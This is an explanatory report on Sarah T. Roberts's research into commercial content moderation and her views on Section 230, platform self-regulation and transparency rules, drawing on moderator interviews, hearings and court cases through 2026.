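# Sarah T. Roberts on platform regulation, Section 230 and accountability

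## Who Roberts is and what she found about moderators

Sarah T. Roberts is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) who studies people paid to screen other people's online posts. She named their work "commercial content moderation" and described it in her 2019 book, *Behind the Screen: Content Moderation in the Shadows of Social Media*. She also comments often on how governments should treat platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. Her policy views grew out of what moderators told her about their jobs. They cover Section 230 (the 1996 US provision that shields online services from most liability for users' posts), the rules that companies write for themselves, and the use of software to remove posts.

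Roberts took a degree in French, worked in a campus computer lab, and spent about fifteen years in information technology before she went back to school, as she recalled in *Behind the Screen*, a 2019 Council on Foreign Relations talk. In the summer of 2010, as a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, she read a short New York Times article about Caleris, a call-center company in rural Iowa. Its hourly staff looked through photos and videos that people had uploaded to other companies' sites, and workers in jobs like theirs were burning out. Roberts had been online for almost twenty years and had never heard of such a job. Neither had the professors she asked, some of whom wondered whether computers did that work.

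Roberts finished her doctorate in 2014, taught at Western University in Ontario and then moved to UCLA. In 2022 she worked as a staff researcher at Twitter, according to her UCLA biography page, *Sarah T. Roberts*. An October 2026 UCLA interview, *Midterms, AI and the battle for digital control*, lists her as a professor in gender studies, information studies and digital humanities, and faculty director of the Center for Critical Internet Inquiry, which she co-founded. She is also president of the Association of Internet Researchers for 2025 to 2027, according to the association's *2025-2027 Executive Committee*.

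### From a user's flag to a contractor's decision

In her dissertation, *Behind the Screen*, which gave her later book its title, Roberts (2014) defined commercial content moderation as "the organized practice of screening user-generated content" on websites and social media. The word "commercial" distinguishes this work from that of the volunteers who have kept order in online forums since the early internet. Moderators can check a post before or after it appears, but on many large platforms they check it afterwards, and only if somebody complains. Roberts (2016) pointed out in *Commercial Content Moderation* that posts are therefore up by default and unpaid users have to start the review.

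Her most detailed account of the moderation process comes from three contractors at "MegaTech", her pseudonym for a large Silicon Valley company that hosts videos. She calls them Max Breen, Josh Santos and Caitlyn Brooks. When a viewer flags a video, it goes through automated filters for copyrighted material and pornography. If the filters don't settle the matter, the video joins a queue for human review. By the time Santos worked there, a year after Breen, flags for pornography went mostly to a team in India, while flags for violence and hate speech stayed with the team in California.

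A contractor there pulls videos from the queue in batches of ten. The software cuts each one into stills, about 30 in Breen's time and 40 in Santos's, so the reviewer can usually decide without playing it. The reviewer checks the stills against dozens of pages of internal rules, which the public never sees, and presses a key that matches a rule. The video comes down, stays up, or stays up behind an age restriction. Brooks said the team tried to review every video within an hour of it being flagged. Breen reviewed 1,500 to 2,000 a day, or one every 14 to 19 seconds over an eight-hour shift.

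Moderators can forward suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children by pressing one key. They send suicide threats, and videos that no rule clearly fits, to Security and Policy ("SecPol"), a group of four or five full-time employees who write the internal rules.

In the case of the shooting, SecPol's decision mattered more than anything the contractor could see in the stills. MegaTech kept up very graphic footage of the war in Syria because activists there had few other places to show it, but it took down footage of killings in Mexico's drug war that Santos considered the same content. When he and a colleague objected, they were told the drug war wasn't newsworthy enough. Santos attributed the difference to one SecPol member who cared a great deal about the Middle East. Brooks described the same rule and said she didn't know the reason for it.

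Companies have not always divided the work this way. According to Type Investigations (2016), one small team at YouTube in 2006 reviewed every flagged video and worked out the standards as it went, arguing over cases and taking the worst ones to the founders. The split that Roberts found at MegaTech is now common. Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, told Poynter (2023) that the people who write rules are "a tiny fraction" of those who do this work. He said Twitter had thousands of frontline moderators, many of them employed by contracting firms.

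### Four ways to employ a moderator

Roberts sorted moderation jobs into four arrangements: in-house teams, boutique agencies, call centers and piecework websites. The arrangements differ in what separates moderators from the company whose rules they apply.

For in-house teams, the barrier is their employment contract. Breen, Santos and Brooks worked on MegaTech's own campus, near the people who wrote the rules, but outside labor firms employed them. They could work for a year, had to leave for three months, and could then return for one final year. They earned an hourly wage with no company health insurance, which also meant they couldn't use the climbing wall in the lobby. This bothered Breen, who knew it was a silly thing to mind. Managers told the contractors that they had as much say over policy as the permanent staff, but Santos thought this was plainly untrue. He had watched colleagues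 take on extra projects in the hope of a permanent job and then leave when their year was up.

Boutique agencies sell moderation to companies whose main business is something else. The British agency eModeration, for example, moderated comments and pictures for MTV, LEGO, Hyundai and HSBC. The moderator answers to the agency, which answers to the client, often across an ocean. One moderator Roberts interviewed lived in Scotland, worked for a Canadian agency and moderated almost entirely for North American companies.

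At call centers, the distance is also cultural. They moderate for platforms under contract, often alongside ordinary customer-service work, and their staff in Manila or Gurgaon judge posts by the norms of an audience in another country. Platforms can also move the contract elsewhere. Moderators in Manila told Roberts that their hourly quota had risen from 100 items to 150 and that their team had shrunk from 105 people to 24, which they partly blamed on cheaper competition from India. Akgul (2019), in *Book Review*, reports these figures from the book.

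On piecework sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a task may consist of looking at a single image. In October 2011 Roberts found such tasks offered for one cent each. The worker has no employer in the usual sense and no contact with colleagues or with whoever wants the image checked.

A single company may use several of these arrangements at once. Roberts said in the Council on Foreign Relations talk that, as a result, moderators may not recognize that they do the same kind of work. For example, someone with the title of community manager and someone who labels data to train software may both be doing commercial content moderation.

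### Twelve interviews and many non-disclosure agreements

Many companies treated their moderation rules as trade secrets, arguing that users would game them and competitors would copy them, and made moderators sign non-disclosure agreements as a condition of the job. Roberts suspected that they also wanted to hide how much disturbing material people try to post. In 2013, Microsoft and Google both refused to give a reporter for the US broadcaster NPR access to their moderators. Outsiders could therefore learn how the job worked only from moderators willing to break their agreements and risk dismissal, as several of those who spoke to Roberts did. She changed their names and those of their employers. Staff at about six companies have since told her they are sure that theirs is the one she calls MegaTech.

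The research for the book took about eight years. The dissertation at its core is based on seven long interviews from June 2012 to January 2013: three with the MegaTech contractors, two at the Canadian agency and two with people from an American digital news company. Two of the interviewees were executives. Roberts had first tried call centers in the Midwest without success, possibly because the press coverage of Caleris had made employers wary. She later went to the Philippines and interviewed five call-center workers in Eastwood City, a business district in Metro Manila. Akgul lists more places for the book's interviewees, including Mexico and India. Roberts also read the websites on which moderation firms advertise, including that of Caleris, which used the slogan "Outsource to Iowa, not India".

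Interviews like these are good evidence of how a process runs. Outsiders had no other way to learn about the queues, the hot keys or the unpublished rules. Santos and Brooks separately describe the same treatment of Syria and Mexico, so there is little reason to doubt them on that point. The interviews also show how the work can affect a person. One woman who moderated comments for a news site called herself a "sin-eater", after the villagers in English and Welsh folklore who took on the sins of the dead by eating bread passed over the body. She would slip away from restaurant dinners to check the site because she felt if she didn't read the abuse, someone less prepared would.

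Roberts's interviews can't show how common any of this is. She found people through acquaintances and other interviewees. Breen had recommended Santos for his job, and the agency's chief operations officer supplied the list from which Roberts picked the agency's moderator. People who were content in their work, or frightened of their employer, may never have come forward. Roberts was open about this and argued that depth was the point of the method. Her account also relies on some interpretation. When workers said that the job did them no real harm and then described harm, she gave more weight to the description, which is a reasonable judgment.

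In her talk, Roberts said that moderators in the Philippines had gone from spending about thirty seconds on each item to ten or twelve, while the quota of 150 items an hour in the book works out to 24 seconds each. Both accounts describe a speed-up, but neither provides an industry average. Roberts extrapolated her estimate of about 100,000 moderators worldwide from the tens of thousands that Google and Facebook had reported, not from the interviews, and thought it might be too low.

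Some readers of the book have claimed more than this evidence supports. Jacobin's *The Internet's Invisible Cleanup Crew* (2019) describes a global class of workers united by insecure jobs, falling wages and rising quotas. Roberts does see low pay, low status and short contracts across the industry. But she told the New Yorker, in an interview excerpted in the blog post *The soft underbelly of social media*, that she had tried hard not to claim that every moderator in the Philippines is exploited. For some, the job was better than the others available.

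### Whom moderation protects

Roberts concluded that companies moderate chiefly to protect their brands and keep their sites places where advertisers want to appear. Keeping ugly material away from users is "a great side-benefit", she said in the New Yorker interview, which *Articles repérés par Hervé Le Crosnier* reproduces. She compares platforms to a television network, which would never let passers-by into its studio to do what they liked on camera.

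Roberts reports that boutique agencies sell moderation as "brand management." Santos said that at MegaTech, videos from Al-Qaeda stayed up until a newspaper reported on them, and SecPol wrote a policy on foreign terrorist organizations only after that. In his experience, the rules rarely changed unless there was a legal or public-relations problem.

Protecting a brand can sometimes mean leaving offensive videos up. Breen repeatedly argued that videos of people in blackface were hate speech, and SecPol listened but never changed the rule. Roberts attributes this to the profit motive. Shocking videos draw viewers, she argues, and a platform that seems too strict may lose the audience it offers to advertisers. That is plausible, but it makes her finding hard to test, because almost any decision could be explained as protecting either the brand or the traffic.

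Some of what the contractors told Roberts also fits poorly with the claim that brand protection is the primary purpose of moderation across the industry. Santos said the Syrian footage stayed up because of one employee's convictions. Santos also built a faster way to report suicide threats, and he said the authorities credited the team with preventing nine suicides. The contractors were outside SecPol and were guessing at its motives. The interviews make a good case that brand protection drove many decisions at MegaTech, but they can't establish the claim about the whole industry.

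Roth offers a rival commercial account. In *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD*, Roth (2023) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that platforms remove lawful but unpleasant posts because they have to appeal to their users to survive, and that Twitter's own research consistently found users unhappy with its moderation. The two accounts overlap, since advertisers pay to reach users, but they differ on what happens when users and advertisers want different things. If Roth is right, a company that moderates badly will lose users, so it has good reason to improve. On Roberts's account, the company protects users only as far as it suits the brand, so there is much less reason to leave moderation to the company.

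### From working conditions to public accountability

At the end of the 2019 talk, a questioner asked Roberts whether her main concern was the workers or the power of Facebook and Google. She answered that the workers' welfare had drawn her in and was still her concern, but she had found she couldn't "carve that out" from the rest. She made the same argument in a 2020 UCLA interview, *Groundbreaking Book on Commercial Content Moderation Published in French by La Découverte*, saying that what moderators experience at work and what users see on their screens are parts of one system.

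In one example from the MegaTech interviews, a contractor with no job security had a few seconds to decide whether the world would see a bombed school in Syria, using rules that neither the victims nor the viewers could read. The public, as well as the contractor's employer, therefore has a stake in who makes such decisions, under what conditions and for whose benefit. Roberts believes companies kept the work out of sight partly because "they didn't want to be accountable".

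A reader could accept everything the moderators told Roberts and still not support platform regulation, because labor law could address low pay and psychological injury without changing the rules on what platforms may host. Her argument for regulation also requires the premise that the companies' freedom to decide these things alone is part of the problem. She traces that freedom in the United States to Section 230.

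## Section 230: Roberts's criticism and the case for keeping it

Suppose a video on YouTube falsely accuses a dentist of assaulting her patients. Section 230 doesn't prevent her from suing whoever posted it. But the poster may be anonymous or broke, so she also sues YouTube, and she will almost certainly lose that case. The first of the law's two protections covers hosting. Under it, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided, in the wording quoted by Stanger, Lanier and Tang in *Sunset and Renew*. Defamation consists of publishing a damaging falsehood, so if a court can't treat YouTube as the publisher, the dentist has no claim against it.

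If YouTube takes the video down, the poster may sue in turn. The second protection lets a service remove, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material.

Complaining to YouTube doesn't improve the dentist's legal position, though under the law before 1996 it might have. A newspaper was responsible for what it printed, but a bookseller or newsstand was responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, that it was selling something defamatory. Courts developed such rules to spare distributors an impossible job of monitoring, according to an abstract on LexBlog of a chapter by Gregory Dickinson. In 1997 a federal appeals court held, in Zeran v. America Online, that Section 230 ruled out distributor liability too. A speaker at a 2020 Justice Department workshop objected that the decision "ignored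 300 years of common law", according to notes by Tushnet (2020), in *DOJ Section 230 Roundtable, afternoon*. The difficulty for companies, according to the same notes, is that they can rarely tell whether a statement is false. Even a court's finding may not get a statement removed. In Hassell v. Bird, a judge found a review defamatory and ordered the review site Yelp to remove it. Yelp declined, and in 2018 California's supreme court sided with Yelp.

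Congress wrote the law this way because of two earlier cases. In 1991 a court found that the online service CompuServe wasn't responsible for a defamatory newsletter it had never reviewed. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy screened its message boards. The law professor Danielle Citron told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in October 2019 that companies were safe if they did nothing but took on more responsibility if they tried to moderate. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden drafted Section 230 to remove that penalty for moderating.

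The immunity does not cover federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, and since 2018 it has excluded certain sex trafficking claims. A platform also remains responsible for content it helps create.

### From a wall of modems to YouTube

Roberts set out her criticism in October 2020 in a short essay within Gillespie, Aufderheide and colleagues' nine-author article *Expanding the debate about content moderation* (2020), and in an interview for The Tech Humanist Show's *Episode 12* (2020).

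In the interview, Roberts began by describing what an internet company was in 1996. She once knew a man whose local internet service provider was essentially a room with a large connection and a wall of modems. Customers dialed in, and he connected them to the rest of the internet. Roberts thinks it made sense to protect a business like his from liability for what its customers sent.

YouTube, by contrast, pays its successful producers and runs studios for them in Los Angeles and other large cities. Roberts said the "firewall" between passing media along and producing it is gone, but the legal environment designed for the man with the modems is still in place.

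She then argued that the immunity gives platforms "incredible discretion", since they escape the liability that most media companies face. She cites the legal scholar Olivier Sylvain on this point. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Toward a Clearer Conversation About Platform Liability*, a reply to Sylvain, recounts his argument that Section 230 makes it easier to harass women and ethnic minorities. Roberts herself compared platforms with radio, where nobody could say the seven words on which the comedian George Carlin built a routine.

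Roberts said companies use this discretion to benefit their shareholders, because the law requires publicly traded companies to make money for them. A moderation policy may also serve the public, but if the two interests diverge, she said, "we know which one they're going to fall under". This repeats her finding about brand protection and adds that, because of Section 230, nobody can make the companies choose differently.

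Roberts's account of the history is weaker than she makes it sound. Prodigy screened its message boards, and Congress wrote Section 230 partly to protect services that did so. The law's protection for removing posts would be of little use to a company that never looked at what it carried. Her point about how much has changed since then is stronger. A lawmaker who helped to adopt the law, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee Hearing on Section 230*, compared the internet of the time to a baby in its crib. The lawmaker said that a platform whose algorithms choose posts for each user is "more than just a conduit" and shouldn't be immune from having a court examine the harm.

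Her comparison with radio doesn't support her argument much either. The rule against Carlin's seven words came from federal regulation of the airwaves. It never applied to newspapers or books, and repealing Section 230 wouldn't extend it to YouTube. Company law also doesn't force directors to take every profitable decision, since American courts give them wide latitude. Her prediction about what companies will do could still be right, but because of commercial pressure more than legal duty.

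Roberts was still as critical in her October 2026 interview with UCLA, where she said that the companies "continue to enjoy unprecedented indemnity" through "things like Section 230" and that governments must attend to protecting their citizens. However, she has not said what should replace the current law. She does not call for repeal or any particular amendment in the 2020 essay, the interview or any other known statement, so describing her as a supporter of repeal is an inference from her criticism.

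### The trade clauses

Roberts ends her argument with Section 230's effect on other countries. Law professors had told her that the law would soon stop mattering because it applied only in the United States and the platforms were expanding worldwide. She thinks the opposite happened. The companies took their American practices abroad, and language similar to Section 230's then began to appear in trade agreements. She therefore calls moderation under Section 230 "a tool of soft power" for American companies.

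Article 19.17 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement, closely follows Section 230. It bars the three countries from treating a service as the source of its users' material when they decide who is liable for harm. Groups on both sides of the dispute describe the article as following Section 230, including the News Media Alliance, a publishers' group, in *House Leaders Call for the Removal of Section 230 from USMCA*, and Engine, which advocates for start-ups, in *Don't expand the USMCA grievance list*. A 2019 agreement with Japan contains similar language, according to The Hill's *Lawmakers hit Trump administration for including tech legal shield in trade negotiations*.

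Roberts is less exact about how the clauses got into trade agreements. She wrote that Katherine Oyama of Google told the 2019 House hearing that Google and other companies "were adding" them. Oyama said of Section 230 at the hearing, "We would support its inclusion in USMCA or any other modern digital trade framework." She was endorsing a clause that the US Trade Representative had negotiated. Google may well have lobbied for it, but her endorsement doesn't prove that it did.

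Roberts also named the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, as an ally of the companies that had "lobbied for or supported" such clauses. EFF had given her an award for her research two years earlier. At the hearing, Representative Gus Bilirakis said he understood that EFF had argued for putting the language in trade deals to protect the law at home, and he entered a January 2018 EFF blog post into the record. He asked Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, whether the purpose was to stop Congress from revisiting the law. She answered "No," denying that motive but not addressing his account of EFF's earlier position. The exchange is some evidence that EFF supported the clauses, but not that it lobbied for them. "Allies" is also a loose word for EFF, which defends Section 230 to protect users' speech and complained at the same hearing that platforms remove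 too much of it.

Members of both parties shared Roberts's worry about democratic control. *Pallone and Walden Urge Lighthizer Not to Include Section 230* (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, 2019) reports that the committee's Democratic chairman and senior Republican wrote to the Trade Representative in August 2019. They took no view on Section 230 itself but thought it "inappropriate" to export the language while Congress was still debating it. Representative Jan Schakowsky called the clause "a gift to big tech", according to Carrier Management (2019). Oyama answered that copyright provisions in NAFTA had never stopped Congress from changing copyright law, Reason (2019) reported.

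Roberts calls these agreements "secret", which describes the negotiations better than the result. The three governments had signed the USMCA about a year before the hearing, and its text was public. By the time her essay came out, the agreement had been in force for almost four months. It gave Mexico three years to comply with Article 19.17 and let each country comply through existing law and court decisions. Roberts predicted an "exponential leap" in the power of American platforms, which seems too strong for a clause that gives countries this much flexibility.

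### What a platform would do if it could be sued

At the House hearing, Schakowsky asked whether any of the witnesses wanted to abandon Section 230. None did, including the three who wanted to change it. They were reluctant largely because of how companies respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

Steve Huffman, the head of the discussion site Reddit, said that without the immunity his company would have to either stop looking at what users posted, so that it wouldn't know about anything illegal, or remove whatever looked remotely risky. McSherry added that a duty to investigate every complaint would let people silence others by flooding a service with complaints about them.

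Roberts's findings at MegaTech make this fear more believable. Reviewers there had only seconds for each flagged video, which is enough to spot a beheading but not to find out whether a dentist had assaulted her patients. If leaving up a video accusing the dentist could lead to a lawsuit and taking it down could not, the company would tell its reviewers to take it down, whether or not the accusation was true. This is an inference from Roberts's evidence, not an argument she makes.

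Congress already removed part of the immunity for sex trafficking in 2018, extending liability to services that "knowingly facilitate" the crime. Citron had helped congressional offices with the wording, but the outcome disappointed her. She told the hearing that some services had become far too aggressive toward sexual expression and others had done nothing, which was the old Prodigy problem. She offered no measurements, but her testimony carries more weight because she favors reform.

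Small services have less money to spend on lawyers. Engine, which campaigns for start-ups, estimated in 2021 that a start-up would pay $15,000 to $40,000 to defend one lawsuit over users' content with Section 230 in place, and more than $100,000 without it. Sullivan (2023) gave these figures in written answers to a Senate committee. The exact amounts deserve some caution given Engine's interest in the issue, but a case that ends early is bound to cost less than one that doesn't. Roberts's co-authors, Gillespie and colleagues, warned in their introduction that regulation written with Facebook or YouTube in mind would probably apply to every service, and could strengthen the biggest companies because they can best afford to comply.

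The most serious problem for Roberts's argument is the First Amendment. In Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 case about Texas and Florida laws restricting moderation, the Supreme Court's majority reasoned that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed of other people's posts according to its own content rules. The government therefore can't simply tell YouTube which lawful videos to carry, and much of what Roberts's moderators dealt with was lawful. Repealing Section 230 would give the dentist a possible claim, but even then nobody in the United States could successfully sue MegaTech merely for hosting the blackface videos that Breen objected to.

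Section 230 still matters when platforms remove posts, because it ends weak lawsuits early. Oyama said that people whose posts YouTube takes down sometimes sue for defamation or on other grounds. The Cato Institute's *Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230 Protections* argues more broadly that the law made moderation possible by removing the legal penalty for attempting it.

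### Immunity with conditions

"We should keep Section 230", Citron wrote in an op-ed excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Fix Section 230 and Hold Tech Companies to Account* (2021), but "condition it on reasonable content moderation practices". Under her proposal, a court would look at a company's practices as a whole instead of asking whether it handled one post correctly. A platform with clear rules and a working complaints process could make a mistake about the dentist and keep its immunity, while a site that encouraged abuse would lose it.

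Her example at the House hearing was a man whose ex-partner impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent strangers to his home. The man contacted Grindr about 50 times without success. After he sued, Grindr said that its technology couldn't track the impersonator's internet address. Scruff, a smaller dating app, banned the address right away. Scruff's response also counts against the idea that only large companies can afford to behave responsibly.

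Franks (2024), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, likewise argues that Congress meant to reward services that restrict harmful content, and that the courts have read the law differently. Her account of Congress's aim fits the removal clause, but the hosting clause does not require services to restrict harmful content, which is why Citron wants to add that condition.

McSherry called a reasonableness standard "terrifying" for a litigator. Citron expects judges to apply it when a company asks for dismissal at the start of a case. But at that stage a judge normally must accept the plaintiff's alleged facts, and a competent lawyer can allege that almost any company moderated unreasonably. Many cases would then continue into the expensive part of a lawsuit, where a small company may have to settle. Citron's standard is better targeted than repeal, but it would probably lose some of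 the early dismissals that Section 230's defenders value most.

Stanger and colleagues want Congress to let Section 230 expire and then renew it without protection for algorithmic virality. This proposal is the closest to Roberts's complaint that platforms are no longer passive, although she hasn't endorsed it. The advocacy group Public Knowledge also wants changes but opposes repeal.

Repeal has supporters in Congress. Shortly before Section 230's thirtieth anniversary in February 2026, Representative Harriet Hageman released a bill that she called reform. Techdirt, a technology site that strongly defends Section 230, said the bill amounted to repeal. The law was still in force in late October 2026, when Roberts complained about it to UCLA.

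### The 2026 verdicts

Meanwhile, plaintiffs have found a way around the immunity. In March 2026 Meta lost a jury trial in Los Angeles over a young woman's claim that its services had addicted her to social media. Her case was a bellwether, a test for many similar ones. Rulings in California and New Mexico have focused on how the companies designed their products instead of what users posted, according to Mobile Dev Memo's *Considering the future of Section 230*. The reasoning is that features such as endless feeds and autoplay are the company's own work, so a plaintiff can blame them without treating the company as the publisher of anybody's post.

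Roberts mentioned "record-breaking judgments" against Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, and in the same answer called the companies' immunity unprecedented. Companies that lose such cases are not immune from everything, so the two remarks are hard to reconcile. But the verdicts also support part of her argument. She had argued in 2020 that the law failed to separate what a platform does from what its users say, and the verdicts depend on that separation. Her remaining objection is that lawsuits come after the harm has occurred.

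A jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and it may be wrong about what caused the harm. Masnick and Bode (2026), who are hostile to these lawsuits, point out that the plaintiff in Los Angeles had also suffered trauma from her mother. In July another teenager dropped his case just before trial, after he had to disclose that he had asked ChatGPT what his father meant by saying the case would make him a million dollars. One weak case doesn't discredit the others, but it is hard to separate the effect of a feed from other influences on a teenager's life. Defenders of Section 230 also fear that companies will respond to large damages by adding age checks and removing lawful posts, and they expect repeal to lead to the same over-removal.

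Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers recommendations. In Anderson v. TikTok, a 2024 case over a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok showed her a video of a choking "challenge", the Third Circuit ruled that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover. In M.P. v. Meta the following year, the Fourth Circuit ruled that arranging users' posts by algorithm is part of publishing them, which Section 230 does cover. The Third Circuit relied on Moody. If a feed is a platform's own expression, as the court reasoned, the First Amendment protects it from the government, but it is harder for the platform to argue that the feed is information provided by somebody else.

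In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers Silicon Valley, ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company that is immune from suit can usually appeal as soon as a judge refuses to dismiss the case. A company that has only a defense must normally wait until the case ends to appeal. Masnick and Beadon (2026) argue that the ruling removes the law's main benefit, getting bad cases thrown out "at the earliest moment". Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, a critic of the large platforms, welcomes the wider trend. As Tech Policy Press (2026) summarizes her view, courts are finally starting to treat feeds as products.

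Courts are narrowing the immunity without action by Congress, mostly for what platforms do themselves, where Roberts's criticism is strongest. These rulings have little bearing on the decisions she studied. MegaTech's Syrian and Mexican videos, for example, were probably all lawful to show, so a court that held the company liable for an addictive feed would have no reason to ask why it kept one set and removed the other.

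## Self-regulation and transparency

The public learned that MegaTech treated videos from Syria and Mexico differently only because contractors told Roberts. The company wrote the rule, applied it and heard the only objections to it, and it did not have to explain the rule to anyone. Roberts distrusts this kind of self-regulation because she expects companies to put revenue before the public good, and secret rules make it hard to notice when they do.

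### How secret rules became public

American law barely requires companies to report how they make moderation decisions, Roberts told The Tech Humanist Show in 2020. Some companies had begun to publish rules they once guarded closely, which she attributed to pressure from the public and advocacy groups, and to the "constant threat" of regulation. In her essay for Gillespie and colleagues, she credited moderators first, because they were among the first to see the effects their decisions could have. Journalists, academics and civil society groups then took up what the moderators had revealed.

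Facebook's record fits her account. In May 2017 the Guardian published leaked copies of the company's internal moderation rules. Facebook released its own version in April 2018, two weeks after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress. The company said it wanted people to understand its decisions. That may be true, but it had been making those decisions for more than ten years before it published the rules.

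In 2019, Roberts gave the Council on Foreign Relations a list of pressures on companies, with regulation first. She also named moderators' lawsuits, bad press, academic research, labor organizing and the fear of losing users, and she thought a company could use good moderation as a selling point. So she accepts that companies sometimes improve without a new law, but mostly when they risk losing money or users.

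### Twitter in the fall of 2022

Elon Musk took over Twitter on October 27, 2022, and quickly fired Vijaya Gadde, its head of legal and policy. On November 4 he laid off about 3,700 employees, roughly half the staff. Yoel Roth, who still ran trust and safety, said his department had lost only 15 percent of its people and a smaller share of its frontline contractors. He resigned within a week. Twitter then cut about 4,400 of its 5,500 contractors, according to the podcast Community Signal. WIRED's *Twitter’s Moderation System Is in Tatters* (2022) dates that cut to November 12.

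Roberts published *Elon Musk's Twitter shows its dark side* (2022) in the Los Angeles Times on November 8, before most of the contractors lost their jobs. She argued that Musk saw moderation as the removal of controversial opinions and overlooked its other tasks, such as keeping out spam and bots and obeying different laws in each country. She wrote that Twitter was already more permissive than its closest competitors and allowed consensual adult sexual content. She compared Musk's Twitter to a car with "iffy brakes" on a road without guardrails, and worried about an owner who "polls his fans" and changes the limits at will.

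Her evidence that things were already worse was thin. She cited Montclair State University researchers who had measured a spike in hate speech during Musk's first 12 hours, which is little evidence of a lasting change. Roth had said at the time that much of the abuse came from an organized trolling campaign, with about 300 accounts posting one slur more than 50,000 times.

Roberts predicted more firmly on the podcast in mid-November that Twitter's systems would start breaking, that nobody would be left who could repair them, and that the company would lose control of what people posted. She had worked at Twitter earlier that year on the tools moderators used, and people who had recently left the company were telling her this. They knew the systems well, though some of them may also have been angry about the layoffs.

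The site had outages, including one in March 2023 that briefly stopped links from working, but it didn't collapse. Her prediction about moderation was more accurate. Hickey and colleagues (2025), in PLOS One, found that the weekly rate of hate speech in English was about 50 percent higher than in the months before the purchase, and that it stayed high until at least May 2023. However, the rise began shortly before Musk took over, so the study doesn't establish that the layoffs caused it.

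The company's own figures are harder to interpret. TIME reported that Twitter suspended 1.3 million accounts in the second half of 2021, and Twitter's data attributed about 105,000 of those suspensions to hateful conduct. The company, by then renamed X, didn't publish another full global report until September 2024. According to that report, X had suspended 5.3 million accounts in six months, but only 2,361 for hateful conduct. Hateful posts might have become rarer, but X had also started limiting the reach of such posts instead of suspending the users who posted them, and it had fewer people to review them. The totals don't show how much each of these changes contributed to the drop.

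Twitter had been one of the more open companies. According to New America's *The Dangers of Elon Musk’s Twitter Purchase*, it came first in a 2022 ranking of large technology companies, largely because of its content policies and relatively detailed moderation data. Musk assured advocacy groups that he wouldn't restore banned accounts until Twitter had a clear process, and he announced a moderation council. Nobody could hold him to his promise, and on November 19 he restored Donald Trump's account after a poll of Twitter users. The council never met. Musk said the groups had broken their side of a deal by urging advertisers to leave.

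This episode doesn't fit well with Roberts's claim that companies follow revenue. General Mills, Volkswagen and General Motors paused their advertising within days, but Musk kept cutting. Roberts said he was about to "completely tank" the part of Twitter that made money. He had taken the company private, so he no longer answered to public shareholders. Twitter is better evidence for a different objection to self-regulation, that voluntary rules last only as long as the owner wants them, whether or not the owner is chasing profit.

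### The case for leaving it to companies

Roberts herself supplied a good argument for self-regulation. She told Marketplace's *Under Elon Musk's leadership, Twitter faces content moderation challenges* (2022) that claims could change by the hour during the pandemic, and that judging them took people who knew the subject, the company's rules and the local law. No legislature could make those judgments quickly enough.

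Companies have also done useful work that no law required. Ralph Spencer, who worked at America Online for 20 years, told Community Signal how his team searched the service for child abuse images, though it could have waited for complaints. He reviewed more than 98,000 images to build a database of digital fingerprints, which America Online offered to other companies and several adopted. Spencer said that not every company searched, which is the usual weakness of a voluntary effort.

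The strongest reason to leave moderation to companies is to keep governments from deciding what people may say. Government control would be especially dangerous for the activists whose videos were reviewed by the contractors Roberts studied, because those activists are often filming the authorities. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Regulate and Not Regulate Social Media*, the legal scholar Jack Balkin supports some regulation but rejects content rules for basic services such as the domain name system.

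But self-regulation doesn't limit government influence as much as this argument assumes. Politicians can pressure a company in private, and the company can change its rules to please them. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, would drop its fact-checkers and lift restrictions that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ people from hate speech, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Why Meta fired its fact-checkers and what you can do about it* (2025). Zuckerberg said that efforts at inclusion were increasingly used to shut down opinions. When a reporter asked Trump, who was about to return to the presidency, whether Meta was responding to his threats, he said, "Probably."

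These are good reasons not to let officials write content rules, but weaker reasons to let companies keep their own rules secret, because a company can publish what it did and still make every decision itself.

### Numbers, notice and appeal

Roberts helped write one such proposal, *Santa Clara Principles 1.0* (Raicu, Suzor and colleagues, 2018), which sets out the minimum that companies should disclose about moderation. She was one of four individual authors, alongside four organizations that included EFF, which she later criticized over the trade agreements. The principles came out of a private workshop in Santa Clara, California, in February 2018, and the group published them that May.

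The Santa Clara Principles call for numbers, notice and appeal. Under the first, a company should report, ideally every quarter, how many posts and accounts were flagged and how many were removed or suspended. It should break down the totals by rule, post format, user location and source of the complaint, so that readers can tell government flags from those of ordinary users.

If MegaTech had followed these principles when it took down a video of a killing in Mexico, the person who posted it would have received a notice identifying the video and the exact rule it broke, and explaining how the company had found it and how to appeal. Someone who hadn't made the first decision would then have reviewed the video, considered any new information and explained the result.

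That would have been a great improvement for the person who posted the video, but it wouldn't have revealed that MegaTech treated similar footage from Syria differently, or why. The principles also don't specify how long a reviewer should get, so the second reviewer at MegaTech might have had to decide as quickly as the first.

The 2018 edition of the Santa Clara Principles doesn't cover moderators' working conditions, which is surprising given who helped write it, though they called it a starting point. In 2021 a coalition of organizations published a longer second edition. It asks companies to show that moderators understand the language and culture of the posts they judge, for example by publishing the number of moderators by language and location. Like the first, it doesn't ask about pay, quotas, contracts or psychological care.

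Both editions are voluntary. Twelve large companies endorsed the principles, including Apple, Facebook, Google, Reddit and Twitter, and the second edition says that many of the largest companies had become more open since 2018. However, companies did not always follow the principles. When EFF rated sixteen platforms in 2019, only Reddit met all six of its standards, which included notice and appeals. Twitter later went almost two years without a full report under its new owner, despite having endorsed the principles.

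### Europe's reporting duties

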